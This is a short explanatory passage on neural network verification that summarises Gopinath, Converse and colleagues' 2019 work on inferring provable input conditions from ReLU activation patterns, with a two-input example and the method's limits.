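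Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) also derive conditions from the model in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, but they can prove that the conditions hold. They look for a pattern of active and inactive ReLUs that guarantees a certain output, and translate it into inequalities on the inputs. In their example, a small network with inputs x₁ and x₂ always chooses class 1 when x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. This proves the network's output in that region, but someone still has to know whether class 1 is correct there.

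The regions can also be too small to serve as a specification. Gopinath and colleagues note that a condition derived from one input's full pattern may hold only for that input and a few nearly identical ones.
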